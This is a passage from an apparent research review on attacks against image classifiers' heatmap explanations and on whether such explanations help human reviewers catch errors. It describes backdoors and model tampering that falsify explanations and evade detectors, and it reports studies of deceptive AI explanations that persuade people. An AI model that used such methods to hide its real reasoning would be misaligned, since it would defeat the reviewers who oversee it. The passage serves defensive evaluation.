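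If that is right, an image built to fool one method should often fail against another, and in their tests it usually did. Under an ordinary attack, CAM maps differed from the clean ones by 0.22 per pixel. Under a joint attack aimed at the input gradient, they differed by 0.24, so targeting the gradient map did not bring the CAM map any closer to the clean one. Attacks did carry over somewhat between other pairs of methods. For example, attacks aimed at CAM reduced the difference in RTS maps from 0.22 to 0.13.

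This suggests showing the reviewer two maps from different methods. But heatmap methods also disagree on clean pictures, as Sarpong and Commey's survey shows, so disagreement is weak evidence of an attack unless someone has measured how often it occurs without one. Zhang and colleagues also point out that an attacker who knows about both methods can target both.

For integrated gradients, Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how little the map can change. If the clean picture is the baseline for the altered one, the pixels' credits must add up to the change in the classifier's output, so their absolute values must add up to at least that much. An attack that raises the wrong class's score from 0.02 to 0.98 must therefore leave at least 0.96 of credit in the map, which is only about 0.00002 per pixel if spread evenly over 224 by 224 pixels. They accept that the limit doesn't rule out effective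 attacks, and a reviewer doesn't have the clean picture to use as a baseline.

An ordinary detector may also miss a joint attack. One common type smooths the picture slightly and raises an alarm if the classifier's answer changes. It caught about 99% of the joint attacks on MASK and RTS. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to this detector, it caught only 16.5% for MASK and 3.4% for RTS, and the heatmaps stayed about as close to the clean ones as before.

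### A patch that the heatmap leaves dark

An adversarial patch should be the easiest attack for a heatmap to reveal, because a small area causes the wrong label. Subramanya and colleagues used this to test heatmaps. If the attacker can change only the pixels in one corner, the cause of the wrong label must lie in that corner, and a heatmap that doesn't highlight it is misleading. This test avoids a problem they had raised with the experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues, where the cause of the label might really have moved.

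Their patch covered 64 by 64 pixels in the corner of a 224 by 224 picture, or 8.2% of the area. They designed it with white-box access to make the model output a randomly chosen wrong label and to keep Grad-CAM from highlighting the patch. The table shows how often the model output that label and what share of the heatmap's total fell on the patch.

| Network | Ordinary patch: wanted label | Ordinary patch: share of heatmap | Hidden patch: wanted label | Hidden patch: share of heatmap |
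|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 99.98% | 76.3% | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 100% | 61.9% | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.6% | 5.3% |

An evenly coloured heatmap would put 8.2% of its total on the patch, and the hidden patches received no more than that. Hiding the patch lowers the attacker's success rate, most clearly on VGG19. The success rate barely fell when the attacker wanted any wrong label rather than a particular one. In that case, the classifier kept its original answer for only 0.05% of the pictures, and 2.6% of the heatmap fell on the patch.

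Each cell in the layer that Grad-CAM reads depends on a wide area of the picture, so a patch can change the values in cells that lie over other objects. This is probably how the patch avoids being highlighted, though Subramanya and colleagues don't test this explanation.

They noticed that an unusually dark corner could reveal the patch, so they designed another version that spread the colour more evenly. It succeeded 83.5% of the time, with 15.0% of the heatmap on the patch.

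Changing the heatmap method helped the defender somewhat. On a network trained with extra guidance about which parts of the image to use, the hidden patch received 3.2% of the Grad-CAM total. When Subramanya and colleagues instead made the heatmap by sliding a small black square over the picture and recording the drop in score, the hidden patch received 31.6% of the total, compared with 80.4% for an ordinary patch. A reviewer might notice the 31.6%, since it is nearly four times the patch's share of the image area.

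For the same network, they also designed one patch per target class and tested it on pictures not used in the design. For 19 of the 20 classes, the patch produced the wanted label at least 84% of the time, and for all 20, less than 4% of the heatmap fell on the patch. Some ordinary patches also avoided the heatmap, though they weren't designed to. The one for "bus" worked on 92.6% of pictures, and 0.0% of the heatmap fell on it.

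All these patches are plainly visible. Subramanya and colleagues show a French bulldog labelled "soccer ball", with a patterned square in the corner of the image, and no attentive person would accept that label. The patches are dangerous when reviewers have learned to follow the heatmap, or when the patch looks like part of the scene.

### Tampering with the model before use

Someone who trains, supplies or stores a model can falsify its heatmaps without changing any images. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon fine-tuned trained networks to produce false heatmaps while still classifying correctly. Their motivating example is a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race and sex. The developer adjusts the model so that its explanation no longer shows these features, rather than fixing the model, and a regulator who checks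 accuracy and explanations finds nothing wrong.

Heo and colleagues tried several kinds of falsification on ImageNet classifiers. For each kind, they set a threshold and counted the pictures that passed it. The table shows the results when they targeted Grad-CAM.

| What the falsified map should do | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the frame of the picture | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
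| Darken the regions that were brightest | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Move the centre of the colours | 81.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |
| Show the fire engine when asked about the elephant | 1.0% | 76.0% | 4.0% |
| Show the elephant when asked about the fire engine | 70.0% | 87.5% | 0.0% |

Making a map useless was thus much easier than making it point at a specific wrong object. The first three rows are based on 10,000 pictures, and the last two on only 200 composite ones. The percentages also depend on thresholds that Heo and colleagues chose and call conservative for the swaps. Accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 2.7 percentage points in all these cases, so a buyer who had never seen the original model would have no reason to be suspicious.

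Heo and colleagues tested whether the extra training had changed what one tampered DenseNet121 relied on, which would make its new maps true. They disturbed parts of each picture and recorded how much the score dropped. Disturbing the regions that the original map ranked highest lowered the tampered model's score about as much as the untouched model's. Disturbing the regions that the new map ranked highest lowered the tampered model's score less than disturbing random regions did. The tampered model was still using the old evidence, so the new map was false. This is stronger evidence of a false map than any of the same-label attacks on single pictures provide, because in those attacks the model may have changed which evidence it uses.

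The falsification often spread to heatmap methods that Heo and colleagues hadn't targeted, though unevenly. Tampering aimed at LRP, which passes credit back through the network layer by layer, usually affected Grad-CAM too, but tampering aimed at Grad-CAM affected LRP less. A method that averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the picture was harder to fool. Falsifying its maps convincingly lowered the model's accuracy by about ten percentage points, counting an answer as right if the true class was among the top five. Any acceptance test should detect a loss that large.

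A tampered model of this kind always gives false heatmaps, so it risks discovery whenever someone checks them. A model with a backdoor avoids this by behaving normally until a picture contains a certain mark, called the trigger. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, built backdoors that control both the heatmap and the label. The attacker must control the training or be able to replace the finished model, and afterwards only needs to get the trigger into the picture.

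They describe three uses of the trigger. It can produce a chosen heatmap without changing the label. It can change the label and direct the reviewer's attention elsewhere, which they call a red herring. Or it can change the label but keep the heatmap the original model would have given, so the map shows neither the trigger nor the new label. They report that this last version can also get past programs that look for backdoors in heatmaps.

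Noppel and colleagues tested the red herring on a small network for the 32 by 32 pixel photographs of CIFAR-10, with "automobile" as the false label. Without the trigger, the network's accuracy stayed between 91.0% and 92.0%, compared with 91.9% before the tampering. With the trigger, it labelled 99.6% to 100% of pictures of other things "automobile". When the target heatmap was a fixed, blurry pattern, Grad-CAM reproduced it almost perfectly, with an average squared error that rounded to 0.000. The pattern was meant to look like a failure of the heatmap software, so that a reviewer would set the case aside.

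Plain gradient maps were harder to control, with an error of 0.091 for the same pattern. On pictures without the trigger, the tampering moved gradient maps about twelve times as far from the original model's maps as it moved Grad-CAM maps, so someone who still had the original model could discover the tampering by comparing the two models on those pictures. In an earlier test, where the trigger was meant to change only the map, accuracy on triggered pictures fell to 81.6% with gradient maps, compared with 89.3% with Grad-CAM.

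Grad-CAM may appeal to a buyer because it passed the sanity checks of Adebayo and colleagues and its smooth blobs are easier to read than the speckle of a gradient map. But an attacker has to control only a small grid of values to falsify it, and both Heo and colleagues and Noppel and colleagues could do so almost at will.

### When the person sees the picture too

All the success rates so far are based on comparing heatmaps with other heatmaps, but a reviewer also sees the image. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) presents a framework for attacks in which a person judges the input, the label and the explanation together. Under this framework, the right strategy for the attacker depends on the type of problem, the person's expertise and the purpose of the explanation.

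In practice, the reviewer's expertise matters most. The table shows what one would expect from two kinds of reviewer, based on the logic of each attack rather than on measurements.

| What the attacker falsifies | Reviewer who can identify the object | Reviewer who can't |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap only | Keeps the right label but may lose trust in the classifier | May reject a right answer or act on a false reason |
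| Label only | Sees the error in the picture | May notice it if the colours lie somewhere odd |
| Label and heatmap | Sees the error in the picture | Finds nothing wrong |

A joint attack achieves little against a reviewer who can see that the vehicle is a tank. It matters when the reviewer can't judge the image independently because it is too coarse, the object is too unfamiliar or there is too little time. An organisation would also most want the classifier's help in these cases.

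An attacker who has to get past a human reviewer is limited to wrong labels that the person could believe, such as one vehicle type in place of another. Zhang and colleagues and Subramanya and colleagues mostly drew their wrong labels at random from the other classes, and with 1,000 ImageNet classes, most such labels would look absurd beside the picture. The published success rates therefore don't directly measure how often an attack with a believable label would work. Believable labels might well be easier to reach, since the classifier also tends to treat them as similar to the correct one.

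The purpose of the explanation matters because some users never judge individual labels. An inspector may look through a few hundred heatmaps before a purchase to learn whether the model relies on vehicles or on the roads beneath them. An attacker can deceive the inspector by falsifying the maps, even if every label is correct. Heo and colleagues' tampering with the model would achieve this, but altering a single picture would not. A doctor deciding where to take a tissue sample also acts on the map itself, so a perturbation that moves the highlighted area can do harm even when the diagnosis is correct.

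### From digital pictures to physical scenes

Most of these attacks worked on digital files, with exact control over pixel values. An attacker who can only change the physical scene has a harder task, because paint fades, printers can't reproduce every colour, and the camera's distance and angle alter the pattern before it reaches the classifier. These changes disrupt a joint attack more than an ordinary one, because a joint attack has to control both the prediction and the heatmap. In Subramanya and colleagues' tests on VGG19, hiding the patch from Grad-CAM lowered the attack's success rate by 22 percentage points even under ideal conditions, with the patch pasted into the same corner of every file. Their patches for unseen pictures come closest to physical use, since the attacker doesn't need to know the picture in advance, but these too were digital and in a fixed place.

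An attack might also fail only partly in the field. If a printed patch still changes the label but attracts 30% of the heatmap instead of the 7% the attacker hoped for, an alert reviewer could notice it. To find out how likely this is, a buyer would have to print such patches, photograph them from realistic distances and record the label and heatmap for each photograph.

Not knowing the model is a second obstacle for an attacker. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker with black-box access could train a substitute model and compute the alteration on it, but they left the experiment for later. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues also leave attacks without any feedback from the target to future work. The black-box attacks on confidence scores relied on the fact that an input mislabeled by one network is often mislabeled by another. A falsified heatmap has to survive the change of network and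 possibly a change of heatmap method as well, and Zhang and colleagues found that changing the method alone usually undid it. Keeping the heatmap method secret therefore has some value, at least until the attacker obtains a copy of the system.

Neither obstacle does much against tampering with the model. The attacker knows both the network and the heatmap method, having trained the network to produce misleading heatmaps with that method. The trigger in Noppel and colleagues' simplest test was a white square with a black border, which should be much easier to reproduce on a roof than a pattern of exact pixel values. They added it digitally to tiny images, so its reliability at a distance still has to be tested for any real camera. The buyer's protection here is control over who trained the model and who could have replaced the file since.

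Nearly all the networks in these experiments are convolutional designs from 2019 or earlier. The main exception is the vision transformer that Pesce and colleagues attacked. Its heatmaps were easier to disrupt than ResNet-18's, although the same perturbation generally didn't change its predictions any more than it changed ResNet-18's. This result is a reason not to assume that newer models have more stable heatmaps.

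## Do these cues help people catch adversarial errors?

Comparing heatmaps with one another doesn't show whether they help a reviewer, who also sees the picture and knows something about the objects in it. In three experiments, people saw misclassified pictures along with some of these cues. Two used artificial attacks, and one used natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that classifiers get confidently wrong. The results look contradictory. In one experiment, heatmaps made little difference across a broad range of objects and misled people about dog breeds. In another, they nearly doubled the share of errors that people predicted. In the third, people accepted more false labels when they saw an explanation.

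### Accepting or rejecting a label

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave 320 lay users an online task close to a reviewer's. Each user saw pictures with the label a ResNet-34 network gave them and its confidence score, and judged whether the label was right. 161 users saw pictures from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the other 159 saw pictures of 120 dog breeds.

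Each person worked with one of five displays. One group saw only the picture, label and score. Two groups also saw a heatmap, made by Grad-CAM for one group and by extremal perturbation for the other. Extremal perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that gives the label its highest score. A fourth group saw a heatmap from a separate program that marks the most conspicuous object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training pictures of the predicted class that most resembled the one on screen, called nearest examples. Before every question, all groups read a short definition of the label and saw three random pictures of that class.

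For each of the two tasks, Nguyen and colleagues used 150 pictures that the classifier labelled correctly, 150 that it got wrong without an attack, and 150 adversarial ones. The researchers let the attack change each pixel value by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale, because weaker alterations mostly stopped working once the pictures were saved as JPEG files. Participants didn't know that some of the pictures had been altered.

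The label on an adversarial picture was always wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have scored 100% on those pictures. The share of adversarial labels rejected is therefore informative only alongside the share of correct labels accepted, and the table gives both. It also gives a likelihood ratio like the one in the first section, with the person's own verdict as the cue. This ratio is the share of correct labels accepted divided by the share of adversarial labels accepted.

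| Pictures | Display | Right labels accepted | Ordinary errors rejected | Adversarial errors rejected | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Score only | 86% | 61% | 71% | 3.0 |
| ImageNet | Grad-CAM | 89% | 59% | 70% | 3.0 |
| ImageNet | Extremal perturbation | 87% | 60% | 75% | 3.4 |
| ImageNet | Object finder | 84% | 60% | 72% | 3.0 |
| ImageNet | Nearest examples | 89% | 63% | 75% | 3.6 |
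| Dog breeds | Score only | 75% | 42% | 68% | 2.4 |
| Dog breeds | Grad-CAM | 78% | 39% | 65% | 2.2 |
| Dog breeds | Extremal perturbation | 79% | 32% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Dog breeds | Object finder | 71% | 46% | 67% | 2.2 |
| Dog breeds | Nearest examples | 80% | 33% | 58% | 1.9 |

Nguyen and colleagues state one of the adversarial accuracy figures in their text, 75.07% for nearest examples on ImageNet. The others here are estimates based on the assumption that a third of each group's pictures were adversarial. Adversarial accuracy is then three times the overall accuracy minus twice the accuracy on unaltered pictures. For nearest examples on ImageNet, this formula gives 75.06%, close to the stated figure.

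On ImageNet, the share of adversarial errors that people caught differed by at most about five percentage points across the five displays. Each share is based on roughly 300 answers, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of three or four points. Across all 450 pictures, nearest examples did significantly better than Grad-CAM and the object finder, and the three heatmaps didn't differ significantly from one another.

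The differences on dog breeds are larger. People who saw only the score rejected an estimated 68% of the adversarial labels, while those who also saw nearest examples or the extremal perturbation map rejected 58% or 59%. People with either of these two displays also did significantly worse over all the dog pictures than people with the score alone. Adding a cue made people more willing to agree with the classifier whether it was right or wrong.

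That willingness also reduces needless rejections. Suppose a reviewer gets 1,000 dog pictures, of which 100 are adversarial and the classifier is right about the rest. At the rates in the table, a reviewer with the score alone would accept about 32 false labels and reject about 224 correct ones. Adding nearest examples would change those figures to about 42 and 184, so the reviewer would accept 10 more false labels and reject 40 fewer correct ones. An organisation that only wanted fewer interruptions might accept that, but one that shows these cues as a protection against attack would not.

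The pictures suggest that people went wrong because the heatmaps highlighted the dog, as one would expect, but not a feature that distinguishes its true breed from the predicted one. When the attack made the model label a collie a "Shetland sheepdog", both kinds of heatmap highlighted the dog's face, and the nearest examples showed a breed that looks almost the same. When the attack made it label a cocker spaniel a "Bedlington terrier", the heatmaps highlighted the belly.

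The object finder did about as well as Grad-CAM, although it uses no information from the classifier. On unaltered dog pictures, its users rejected more wrong labels than any other group, but also more correct ones. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to its heatmaps, which often covered the whole dog or something irrelevant and so made people suspicious of the label. A poor heatmap can therefore help people catch more errors simply by making them trust all labels less.

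These results don't show that the confidence score helped anyone. Every group saw it, so the experiment can only measure what another cue added. Testing whether the score itself helps would require a group that saw only the picture and the label.

### Most of the adversarial errors had modest scores

Nguyen and colleagues sorted the classifier's ordinary errors into three equal groups by confidence score: below 0.3, between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.8 or above. They divided the adversarial pictures into three groups of 50 in the same way. If they used the same limits, only a third of the adversarial errors scored 0.8 or above. An attacker trying to get past a reviewer would aim for a larger share of high scores. In the experiments by Hein and colleagues, attacked pictures had an average score of at least 0.999.

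The choice matters because a simple rule would have caught many of these errors without human help. Nguyen and colleagues found that accepting labels with a score of at least 0.55 worked best for ordinary ImageNet pictures. That rule would reject all 50 adversarial pictures in the lowest group and probably many in the middle one. People caught 71% of the errors with the score alone, while the rule would catch at least a third and possibly almost as many as people did.

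For ordinary errors, the figures are available group by group, and people's ability to spot a wrong label fell steeply as the score rose.

| Score of the wrong label | ImageNet, score only | ImageNet, Grad-CAM | Dog breeds, score only | Dog breeds, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 79% | 78% | 67% | 63% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 59% | 60% | 33% | 35% |
| 0.8 or above | 43% | 40% | 26% | 20% |

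People who saw a dog with a wrong label and a high confidence score thus accepted the label about three times in four, or four times in five when Grad-CAM was shown beside it. The score may not be the only reason, because confident errors on ImageNet often involve pictures that could reasonably carry several labels, and people may have accepted some of those labels because they fit. But a confident adversarial error on a dog would probably fool people more often than adversarial pictures do on average.

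Oddly, people rejected adversarial labels more often than ordinary wrong ones, probably partly because some of the ordinary wrong labels were debatable. People may also have seen the alterations. Nguyen and colleagues assumed that the traces were too slight to affect people's decisions, but they didn't test this. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a survey in which 330 people tried to identify perturbed pictures. The survey's example of a highly perturbed picture had a limit of 8 steps per pixel, half the limit that Nguyen and colleagues used. If a strange texture in some of the pictures made people suspicious, they would accept more false labels from a subtler attack.

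Heatmaps would look more helpful to a buyer who tests a product only on ordinary pictures. When Nguyen and colleagues weighted their results to match ImageNet's mix of easy and hard pictures, without adversarial ones, the best rule based on the score alone judged 80.8% of the labels correctly. People shown the score reached 84.8%, and the best heatmap group reached 88.8%. On adversarial pictures, the estimated results for Grad-CAM heatmaps and for the score alone are practically equal.

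### Experts in classifiers

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM rejected 32 of 46 adversarial labels (70%), no better than the estimate for lay users. The six who used nearest examples rejected 47 of 64 (73%). With so few answers, that difference could easily be chance. The gap was wider over all pictures, where the Grad-CAM group was right 68.0% of the time and the nearest-examples group 76.7%. None of the experts worked with the confidence score alone, so it is unclear whether Grad-CAM helped or hurt them.

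These people knew how heatmaps work, but that doesn't help anyone tell a tench from a barracouta, two fish that the attack confused. Knowledge of the objects might matter more. The experiment measured this only roughly, by asking lay users before each question whether they knew the class. On ImageNet, they did between half a point and six points better on classes they said they knew. On dog breeds, the difference was about two points at most, and in three of the five groups people did slightly worse on the breeds they claimed to know. A trained dog judge might do much better, but people's own sense of familiarity was a poor guide to how well they did.

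### Guessing what the classifier will say

Folke and colleagues tested whether people can predict when a classifier will be wrong. Their 160 participants saw a picture and two labels, and guessed which label a ResNet-50 network had chosen. When the network was wrong, the options were its label and the correct one, for example "breastplate" and "accordion". When it was right, the options were the correct label and the class the network most often confuses with it. The participants were split into four equal groups, which received no explanation, heatmaps, example pictures from both classes, or both heatmaps and examples.

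The results are coefficients of a logistic regression. The coefficients that apply to a case add up to a number z, and the formula that turned the linear tank classifier's s into a confidence score converts z to the probability of a correct guess. For natural adversarial images without an explanation, z is −1.06, which gives 26%. Heatmaps add 1.01, which raises z to −0.05 and the probability to 49%. The table gives the share of correct guesses for every combination, for a typical participant and a typical class.

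| Explanation | Natural adversarial images | Ordinary errors | Correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 27% | 97% |
| Heatmaps | 49% | 44% | 95% |
| Examples | 35% | 32% | 88% |
| Both | 47% | 39% | 88% |

Tossing a coin would get 50% in every column. Without an explanation, people did far worse than that on errors because they assumed that the classifier saw what they saw. Heatmaps weakened the assumption, but even with them people only did as well as a coin on the natural adversarial images. (Folke and colleagues write that heatmaps helped about four times as much as examples did. Their own coefficients, 1.01 and 0.46, make it about twice as much.)

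The gain is still valuable if one treats a predicted error as an alarm. In a hypothetical set of 100 natural adversarial images and 900 correctly classified ones, people without explanations would flag 26 of the errors and about 24 right answers. With heatmaps, they would flag 49 errors and about 48 right answers, or about one more false alarm for each additional error found. Examples are much less useful, adding 80 false alarms for about ten more errors found.

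However, a reviewer doesn't usually have to guess the label, because the software displays it. Someone who sees "breastplate" beside a picture of an accordion knows without a heatmap that the classifier is wrong. The experiment by Folke and colleagues is more relevant to people who must decide in advance which kinds of picture a classifier may handle alone, and even for that purpose the evidence is mixed. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that on ordinary images, heatmaps gave people very limited help in predicting a network's output for new pictures. The participants in the Folke experiment had an advantage because they saw a heatmap of the very picture in question, computed for the label they had to guess.

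### When the explanation replaces the picture

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, attacked a ResNet-101 network on pictures from 20 ImageNet classes and lowered its accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. They then showed each altered picture to five crowd workers and asked whether the false label was relevant to it. In a second round, the workers saw only the eight patches of each picture that, according to LIME, contributed most to the false label. Agreement with the false label rose from 22.01% to 30.80%.

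These percentages appear to count agreement only when at least four of the five workers say yes. The attack changed the label from right to wrong on 69.35% of the test pictures. Stock and Cisse also give a corrected error rate, which counts a label as right if four workers accept it. The correction lowers the error rate by 15.26 points for whole pictures and 21.36 points for cut-outs, which are 22.0% and 30.8% of 69.35.

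Stock and Cisse conclude that explanations mitigate the effect of adversarial errors. They have in mind a user who wants the label to make sense. ImageNet gives each picture a single official label even when it contains several objects, so a "wrong" label may describe something that is really there. In one example, the attack changed "jeep" to "ambulance", and the explanation pointed to a red cross in the picture. On unaltered pictures too, more than half of the network's supposed errors had labels that at least four of five workers accepted. If the cut-out draws attention to a tripod that a person had overlooked, accepting "tripod" is reasonable.

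A reviewer whose job is to reject labels planted by an attacker would see the same result as harmful, because the number of false labels accepted rose by 40%, from 22 to 31 in every hundred altered pictures. Stock and Cisse acknowledge that in some cases, such as pictures labelled "torch" and "honeycomb", the label looked wrong in the whole picture but plausible in the cut-out, where the context was ambiguous. They count these cases as mitigation too, and don't say how many there were, although the cut-out removed the evidence that would have shown the reviewer the error.

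The increase may have little to do with the heatmaps reviewers normally see. A cut-out chosen to support "torch" hides most of what contradicts that label, whereas a coloured overlay leaves the picture visible. The experiment also didn't test the correct label or randomly chosen patches, so the rise may have occurred because workers accept more labels of any kind when they see less of a picture. It is best read as a warning against interfaces that crop a picture to its highlighted region.

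### Why the results differ

Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. In the experiment by Folke and colleagues, people could usually recognise the object but didn't know how the classifier had labelled it, and a heatmap gives some information about that. With the dog pictures, people knew the classifier's label but couldn't identify the breed. A heatmap contains no information about the true breed, so it could only make the label look more or less convincing.

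The experiments also involved different kinds of errors. Folke and colleagues think heatmaps helped more with natural adversarial images than with ordinary errors because the classifier was responding to strange features, which the heatmaps showed. The attacks in the other experiments often changed the label only to a similar bird or dog, and the heatmap still highlighted the animal. That highlighting fits both labels, so it doesn't reveal the error the way highlighting in an odd place can.

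The usual tests of heatmap quality don't capture this distinction. Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy with three common measures, all of which give higher scores to heatmaps that fall inside a box a person has drawn around the object. The correlation was at most 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 in the other cases. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies, also reports that automated measures of explanation quality typically diverge from results with people. A buyer therefore can't tell from a high score of this kind on a data sheet whether reviewers will catch more errors.

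### Nearest examples as an alternative cue

Nearest examples gave the best results on ImageNet. The software describes each picture by the values in the network's last convolutional layer, then finds the three training pictures of the predicted class with the closest values. Someone who has never seen a lorikeet can learn from these examples what one is supposed to look like, while a heatmap only highlights part of the picture they already have.

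This information doesn't depend entirely on the altered picture. In one adversarial case, the attack made the network label a bee-eater "lorikeet". The nearest examples were real lorikeets, with a blue and orange pattern that the bird on screen lacked. An attacker who alters only the picture may influence which lorikeets appear, because the search uses the network's own values, but the software will still show only training pictures from that class. The attacks in the previous section showed that heatmaps have no comparable limit.

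Showing only real examples of the predicted class is of little use when that class looks like the correct one. If an attacker wants a lay reviewer to accept "Shetland sheepdog" for a collie, three pictures of real Shetland sheepdogs would make the wrong label more convincing. Someone who tampers with the training pictures could also plant misleading examples. Examples also take up reviewers' attention. In the experiment by Folke and colleagues, they lowered the share of correct guesses on correctly classified pictures from 97% to 88%, though those examples were pairs from both classes, chosen by a different method.

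An obvious improvement would be to also show examples of the second most likely class, so that a reviewer could compare the picture with both classes. This would help only if the true class came second and the reviewer could see the difference. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) reports gains from a related approach that bases explanations on visual matches between pictures. For an operator who has to choose now, the results of Nguyen and colleagues support showing nearest examples only when the classes differ visibly.

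### Are these results a best case?

None of the three experiments included an attacker who tried to control the heatmap. A joint attack would very likely reduce the benefit that Folke and colleagues found, because that benefit seems to come from colours on strange features, and a joint attack can move the colours back to where people expect them. An attacker would gain less from a joint attack with dog breeds, because the colours already lay on the dog, and copying the heatmap of the unaltered picture would put them in much the same place.

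Other features of the experiments made the reviewers' task easier than it might be in practice. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, two thirds of the labels in the scored questions were wrong, which gives people reason to stay alert. Real reviewers may see hundreds of right answers for each error. The researchers also discarded the results of participants who failed simple check questions, so the figures describe attentive people. But these participants had five practice questions and no professional training, and a specialist with years of experience could do better.

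The classifiers date from 2021 or earlier, and current models would make other mistakes. But the difficulty with dog breeds comes from what people know and where the heatmap's colours lie, and a newer, more accurate network doesn't change either.

### Explanations that support a false answer

Testing how a joint attack affects people requires showing them a false label together with an explanation made to support it. The closest evidence comes from text. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) trained a classifier to label film reviews as positive or negative and used Grad-CAM to highlight the words behind each decision. In half of the conditions, they reversed the label and highlighted the words that supported the reversed one. They didn't need a special attack to do this, because Grad-CAM can produce a map for either label.

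The researchers recruited 200 people and kept the answers of the 140 who had spent enough time and varied their replies. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants' agreement that the classification was correct averaged 3.74 for the classifier's real label and 3.58 for the reversed one. The difference is statistically significant but small, even though anyone could check the label by reading the review. The classifier was right about 87% of reviews, so a few of its real labels were wrong and a few reversed ones were right, which narrows the gap slightly. Because no group saw labels without highlights, the study can't separate the effect of the highlighted words from a general habit among paid online workers of agreeing with whatever appears on the screen.

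*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) compared people who saw only a deceptive classification with people who also saw an explanation for it. Its 1,192 participants rated their belief in news headlines before and after a language model classified the headlines as true or false. The study reports that deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones and could strengthen belief in misinformation. Unlike a heatmap, though, a written explanation can introduce false claims.

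Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested what protects people from such explanations. They showed 205 people questions from many subjects, each with an AI system's answer and a short explanation. Of the 40 answers each person saw, 30 were wrong. For each question, people rated their trust in the answer from 1 to 7, then said what they had based the rating on.

| Basis of the rating | Average trust, right answer | Average trust, wrong answer |
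|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| The person's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |

People relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases, and in those cases they trusted wrong answers as much as right ones. When they relied on their own knowledge, they trusted right answers clearly more than wrong ones, but only about 20% of the ratings of wrong answers were made on that basis. The participants chose the basis themselves, and they may have cited their own knowledge mostly on questions that were easy for them. Trust in wrong answers was about a point lower on easy questions than on hard ones. Fan and colleagues had also removed the least convincing explanations beforehand, as a careful attacker would.

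The pattern resembles the one with the dog pictures, where people who couldn't judge the answer themselves relied on whatever accompanied it. It doesn't give a rate for image heatmaps, which contain no argument and which people may ignore. Some recent work on heatmaps doesn't measure error detection. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for instance, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated heatmaps on how much they trusted the classification and whether the explanation seemed sufficient. A heatmap that made a false label more convincing would score well on both.

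A buyer could run the missing experiment on a product's own pictures. It would need believable false labels with scores above the operator's threshold, and four separate groups of reviewers. One group would see only the picture and label, while the others would also see the score, an unmanipulated heatmap, or a heatmap shaped by an attacker. All groups should also judge correctly labelled pictures, to distinguish skill from general suspicion. Reviewers should record their own view of a picture before they see the heatmap, so that it can't influence them, a precaution taken from *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2020). Each group would have to give about 350 independent answers on adversarial pictures to detect a fall from 70% to 60% in the share of false labels rejected, which is roughly as many as each group gave in the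 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

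## How do people respond to wrong confidence scores and poor explanations?

Few researchers have tested people on adversarial images, but many have studied how people respond when an ordinary classifier is wrong, some with doctors instead of paid online workers. Their results are easy to misread because the studies measure different outcomes. Trust is what people say about a system, usually on a rating scale. Agreement is how often they adopt its answer, and accuracy is how often their final answer is right. A confidence score or explanation can change one of these without changing the others.

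How agreement affects accuracy depends on the classifier. Suppose a reviewer accepts or rejects each label, and the classifier is right in a share q of cases. A heatmap then makes the reviewer more willing to accept any label, right or wrong, by d percentage points. The reviewer does better on the right labels and worse on the wrong ones, so overall accuracy changes by

q·d − (1 − q)·d = (2q − 1)·d

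If d is 5 points and the classifier is right 90% of the time, the reviewer's accuracy rises by 4 points, although the heatmap hasn't helped the reviewer tell right labels from wrong ones. If an attack lowers the classifier's accuracy to 30%, the same extra willingness to accept its labels lowers the reviewer's accuracy by 2 points. A gain in accuracy on ordinary pictures is therefore weak evidence that a cue would help under attack, unless people also rejected more of the wrong labels.

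### Scores that are ten points off

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each person gave an answer, saw an AI system's answer with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. On their own, people got about 65% of these photographs right. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that 70% were right in every group. Only the confidence scores differed, averaging 60% for one group of 42 people, 70% for the second and 80% for the third, with individual scores up to 15 points from the average. Everyone judged ten practice photographs, filled in a questionnaire and then judged the 30 photographs that counted.

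Most people thought the inaccurate scores were about right. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI called it overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI called it underconfident. Choosing at random among the questionnaire's three options would have given 33%. The groups also trusted the scores about equally, with averages between 4.9 and 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7.

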